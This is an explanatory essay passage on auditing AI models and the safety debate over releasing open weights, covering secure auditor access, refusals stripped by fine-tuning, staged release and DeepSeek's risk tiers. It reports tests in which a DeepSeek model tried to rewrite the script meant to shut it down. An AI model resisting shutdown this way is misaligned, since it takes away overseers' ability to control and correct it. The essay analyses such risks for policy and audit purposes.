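If OpenAI had published the research model's weights, outsiders could have given it similar hacking tasks and counted how often it cheated, which METR could not do. But they couldn't have learned from the weights what the agents did in July, because running a model doesn't change its weights. That evidence was mainly in the transcripts and messages that OpenAI held. METR also relied on a timeline from Hugging Face for some technical details of the attack.

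Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised payment. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a false entry in the database the assistant consults, a malicious instruction hidden in its input, a model update, or a weak check on payments. If the assistant ran on an open-weight model, a regulator could download the original and test whether it also favoured the product. If it didn't, most of the possible causes would remain, and the regulator would need the firm's logs and database to identify the right one.

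Open weights can make usage harder to study. When a company offers a closed model only on its own servers, it can record every request. The records for a popular open-weight model are spread across many hosts, and people who run it privately may keep none. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy stress the importance of evidence about usage in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), arguing that many of the most important behaviours appear only after release, as people find new uses for a system and change their behaviour in response to it. Tests on downloaded weights would miss those effects, as a company's own tests before release do.

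Other evidence exists only inside the company. An auditor may want to know whether staff ignored a worrying test result, who can get at the weights, or how the company decides that a model is safe to use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that auditors should examine companies as a whole. It also points out that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to the public. In the breach six months later, for example, most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI said was never meant for a product.

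With a fully open model, outsiders could also investigate how a behaviour arose in training, which METR's inquiry left out. They would still lack usage logs and a record of how the developer responded to an incident.

### Secure access for a few or public release for all

A company can let auditors examine a model in depth without publishing it, for example through an interface that runs their programs on the company's servers and returns only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access, because auditors can use any white-box method but can't copy the weights. Such an interface is hard to design well because the results can reveal the weights. If it returns an activation of 2.0 and the product of that activation and a weight, 0.6, the auditor can work out that the weight is 0.3. Doing this for every weight would reproduce the whole model. The company therefore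 needs a way to object to particular requests, and auditors need someone other than the company to settle the dispute.

Auditors can also work at the company's offices, as METR's team did. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Legal safeguards could follow those in financial auditing, which include confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues add measures such as accounts that expire and a log of every file an auditor opens. Cryptographic methods could one day let outsiders verify facts about a model without seeing it, but they are still too slow and cumbersome to use reliably on large models.

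Secure access could allow a deeper audit than downloaded weights because it can include logs, filters, internal reports and interviews with staff. But auditors get only what the company agrees to share, and often have to trust that the material is complete. METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now, and place the best current audits at the lowest. Auditors who download the weights can examine the model itself without relying on the company's claims about it, and can spend a year on a method devised after the model came out.

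Public release is clearly better for **independence**. Anyone can test an open-weight model, including the developer's harshest critics, without needing an invitation or risking the loss of an account. Developers of closed models typically restrict access most for the groups with the least reason to please them. Vadlamani and colleagues find that a company's own staff typically have white-box access, the outside auditors it trusts have grey-box access, and academic researchers and civil society have only black-box access.

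Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. Goyal and colleagues describe embedded evaluators as a small group with a lot of access, and contrast them with a larger body of auditors who are more independent but see less. Brundage and colleagues would protect the independence of selected auditors by making them disclose financial ties, making them wait before moving between auditing and industry, and standardising their terms so that companies can't look for a friendly auditor. These rules would help, but the public would still have to trust a summary of evidence it can't see.

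Secure access prevents leaks much better than publishing the weights does. A company can't take back weights it has published, whereas a badly run audit might expose some details. Evaluators with only grey-box access may still be able to work out a model's size from its token probabilities, and auditors who visit several companies could carry ideas from one to another. But Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a bigger risk for spreading ideas, since rival companies regularly try to hire them.

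The better route depends on the claim someone wants to check. If a company says that its model has no hidden objective, publishing the weights lets many teams test this with methods the company didn't choose. If it says that its filters stop most attacks, or that it has fixed the cause of a breach, an auditor has to examine the company's systems and records. Developers of open-weight models also make this second kind of claim, and auditors can't check it by downloading the weights.

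## Whether releasing weights helps or harms safety

When a developer publishes a model's weights, safety researchers can examine them, but people who want help with an attack can also use them. The developer can't give access to only one of these groups. People who agree on this still disagree about whether release makes AI safer, mostly because they make different guesses about how much each group gains.

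### The argument for release

The safety argument for publishing weights has four premises:

1. Outsiders find flaws that developers miss.
2. They need the weights to find them.
3. Their findings lead to repairs.
4. The gains exceed the harm from added misuse.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter from the technology industry published in July 2026, argues that open weights let a broad community examine models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. It compares this to how transparency can make open-source software more secure.

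Outsiders do find flaws. In November, Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, published tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model did so 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them. However, DeepSeek had commissioned the tests and may already have known about the problem. The comparison with software is also weaker than it sounds, because nobody can read weights directly the way programmers read source code.

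Outsiders need a model's weights to study some flaws but not others. Queries are often enough to find bias or flattery, but they rarely reveal a backdoor, and experiments on reward hacking require retraining. Researchers can do much of this work on any reasonably capable model, so their needs are a good reason to release the weights of some models but a weaker reason to release those of the most dangerous one.

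Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI point out in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a repair reaches people who build on an open-weight model only if they choose to adopt it, while the host of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once. Whether people adopt a repair depends on the flaw. Users of ordinary software install security updates because they would be the victims of an attack, and a hospital whose model leaks patients' details has the same incentive. But someone who wants a model's help making weapons has no reason to install a repair that prevents it. Outsiders' findings can still improve later models, including closed ones, and this may be the largest safety benefit of release.

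Nobody has measured both the gains from releasing weights and the added misuse. The gains are spread over many research projects, while most of the harm might come from a single attack. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted few concrete examples of serious harm from DeepSeek's models, apart from some reported cyberattacks. But the article was about V3.2, which it described as probably too weak to be dangerous, so the lack of examples is weak evidence about today's models. Developers also can't see how people use downloaded copies, so some misuse may go unnoticed.

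### Copies that nobody can recall

People discovered only after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, that it could produce sexual images of children. Transformer reports that the model was eventually taken down but still circulates.

Releasing a model's weights gives users its trained refusals but not the filters that run on the developer's servers. Further training can weaken or remove those refusals, and no known method reliably prevents this. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals have appeared. Someone who wants such a version can therefore use one that others have shared, without needing the skill to make it.

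Concordia AI and Z.AI cite evidence that training on harmless, widely used data can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model to write discharge letters could make it less safe without noticing. The two organizations also cite evidence that removing safeguards releases a greater amount of dangerous ability in larger models than in smaller ones. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering dangerous text out of the pretraining data gives longer-lasting protection.

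### The argument against release

The case for keeping weights private applies only to models with dangerous abilities, and also has four premises:

1. The model would be a serious help to people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks.
2. They couldn't get the same help elsewhere.
3. A closed provider can refuse to help them, while the publisher of an open-weight model can't.
4. The harm would exceed what researchers, defenders and other users gain from the weights.

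Defenders of releasing weights usually argue that a release's marginal risk is small, meaning the harm people could do with the new model minus the harm they could already do with search engines, closed models and older downloads. R Street, a free-market think tank, asks in *Model Panic* whether restricting one provider controls a capability at all, or only decides who gets it easily. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones at hacking in about half a year, so one company's restrictions may not delay attackers for much longer than that.

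Each release raises the baseline against which the next is judged. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer reports that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk of a serious attack by 5%, each could look acceptable on its own, but together they would raise the risk by 63%. Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each model.

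Closed providers don't always keep control either. The letter's signatories say closed models can be breached, be misused or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Keeping weights private didn't prevent the July breach of Hugging Face, but it let OpenAI deactivate the main model afterwards. OpenAI couldn't have done that if copies had been public.

Keeping the strongest models closed also gives a few companies a great deal of power. Their customers can lose access through a price rise or policy change, but nobody can take back a downloaded copy. This makes misuse harder to stop, but it also protects users from the developer. That protection doesn't extend to future models, which only a few developers can afford to train. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that if Europe adopts Chinese open-weight models uncritically, it will replace one dependency with another. Open weights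 also don't stop a government from secretly training a stronger model, a risk that worries Anthropic more than misuse of published models.

Defenders use open-weight models too. The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. A company with a local copy can look for security holes in its network without sending the details to a provider. Anthropic doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone create a pandemic quickly while a defence would take years. The defence argument is therefore more convincing for hacking, since a company can often repair its software within days. Providers can also give defenders early access to a closed model, although small organisations are unlikely to be among the first to get it.

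### Secure access and delayed release

A developer can keep some of the benefits of release without publishing the weights immediately. Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest staged release, access for vetted researchers, or downloads for approved users only. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and other preparations.

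These options suit some people much better than others.

| Who | With secure access only | With public release after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors the company selects | Can examine the model, and perhaps logs and filters | Can also test it without the company's permission |
| University researchers | Can do what the interface allows, for as long as it lasts | Can do nearly everything, on an older model |
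| Critics the company won't approve | Get nothing | Can test the model, but too late to affect its first release |
| Network defenders | Get help if the company selects them | Have to wait, but so do attackers |

Delaying the release of weights hinders most academic research less than secure access does. Someone studying how refusals work can usually wait six months, but can't work around an interface that doesn't allow retraining. A delay is more of a problem for people who want to warn the public about the newest models. Limiting downloads to approved users works only if every one of them keeps the weights secure, since a single leaked copy would have much the same effect as public release.

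A delay helps only if the developer learns something from it, or if defenders use the time. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 90% chance of being harmless, in which case publishing it would do 10 units of good, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it would do 50 units of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Suppose waiting reduces the benefit to 8 but allows tests that would catch a dangerous model, which the developer would then withhold. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If the tests would catch a dangerous model only a third of the time, the expected value of waiting falls to 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × ⅔ × 50, or about 3.9, which is slightly worse than publishing now.

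If a dangerous model would do 500 units of harm and the tests are this poor, the best choice is never to publish. People who agree that the tests are unreliable can therefore reach opposite conclusions about publishing if they disagree about how bad the worst case is.

### The July debate over Chinese models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking of models that write code for web pages, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Later that month, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models.

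The first 25 signatories of the industry letter of 24 July include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, and several of them earn money when people run open-weight models. They accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose prohibiting open weights and want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". That approach suits products that can be withdrawn, but copies of open weights will already be in circulation by the time someone demonstrates a harm. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that rules penalising open-weight models in the United States would leave other countries to lead in them.

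Anthropic has been accused of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. It replied that it had never advocated one, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. It does think open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, because it is hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and impossible to withdraw them. But it argued that a ban on American businesses would not reduce that risk, because legitimate American businesses are not the most likely to misuse a model.

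Anthropic instead wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China, stop companies from training models on rivals' outputs on an industrial scale, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to agree to them. Anthropic says the first two measures would hold back Chinese developers, who make the most capable open-weight models. If these measures worked, the best downloadable models would probably fall further behind closed ones, even without a ban.

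A ban that also covered universities would set back safety research, because the best American open-weight model is well behind the best Chinese one.

### Conditions for release in China

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model with ordinary precautions. They can release a yellow-zone model only in stages or to a restricted group, and must suspend the release of a red-zone model. The thresholds depend on what the model can do once someone has modified it, who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society could withstand the harm. An ability that would be acceptable in a closed model with its provider's safeguards may therefore be too dangerous to release in an open-weight model.

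The framework leaves out the risk of losing control of AI because Concordia AI and Z.AI found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. Concordia AI's own test of DeepSeek's model is a reason to reconsider, because if filters reduce attempts to avoid shutdown from 40% to 12%, people who run the downloaded weights without them are more exposed to that behaviour.

DeepSeek went further on 3 December with a 12-page policy that covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and harmful manipulation. The policy assigns a model to one of three tiers in each area, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, and ChinaTechNews.

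| Tier | How the model compares with others | Conditions for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard evaluation |
| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but weaker than leading closed ones | Analysis of how close it comes to unacceptable outcomes ("red lines"), mitigation, tests without external filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
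| L3 | At least as strong as leading closed models | The committee's approval, and an analysis showing a safety margin below the red lines |

Testing without filters is an improvement because it tests the model in the form people will be able to download. DeepSeek also approves hosted use and publication separately, so it could offer a model through its API without releasing the weights.

The tiers have the same weakness as other marginal-risk tests. If a competitor publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. DeepSeek partly addresses this by requiring its staff to record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well.

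Outsiders would struggle to check the safety margin for L3 models, because DeepSeek promises only to record it internally. Model cards would summarise the test results and give reasons for each release. The ethics committee consists of DeepSeek staff, including people from its product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

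It is also unclear whether the policy still stands. DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by 4 December, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies readers had saved.

### Will there be fewer open-weight models?

The Chinese government could also restrict releases. According to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss options for limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including barring public release. In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described new draft export controls as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long support for open weights. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) had already warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that this support might not last.

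Observers have predicted a Chinese crackdown on open-weight models since January 2025, but the releases have so far continued, according to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Moonshot, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. In the United States, Meta said in August that it planned to release the weights of its flagship Muse Spark 1.2, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. Developers may also start to publish models with some abilities reduced. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have said they will make their advanced models less able to carry out cyberattacks.

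If the supply of open-weight models did shrink, it would affect many governments as well as researchers. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed their approach, 23 built at least partly on an existing open-weight model. Those projects could keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would fall further and further behind newer ones.

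### Publishing data and code is a separate question

Nearly all of this debate concerns weights. None of the Chinese models at its centre is fully open, as KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* points out. An attacker needs only a model's weights to run and retrain it, so also publishing the training data and code would probably add little to the immediate risk of misuse. But it would help outsiders look for documents planted in the training data and trace flaws to their source.

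Releasing training data and recipes carries different risks from releasing weights. Training data can expose personal information, and detailed recipes can help other developers, including hostile governments, build strong models of their own. A developer that filters out dangerous text also has to decide whether to publish the documents it removed, which would put a collection of hazardous material in one place. It could publish the remaining data, so that anyone can search for dangerous text the filter missed, and show the removed documents only to vetted auditors.
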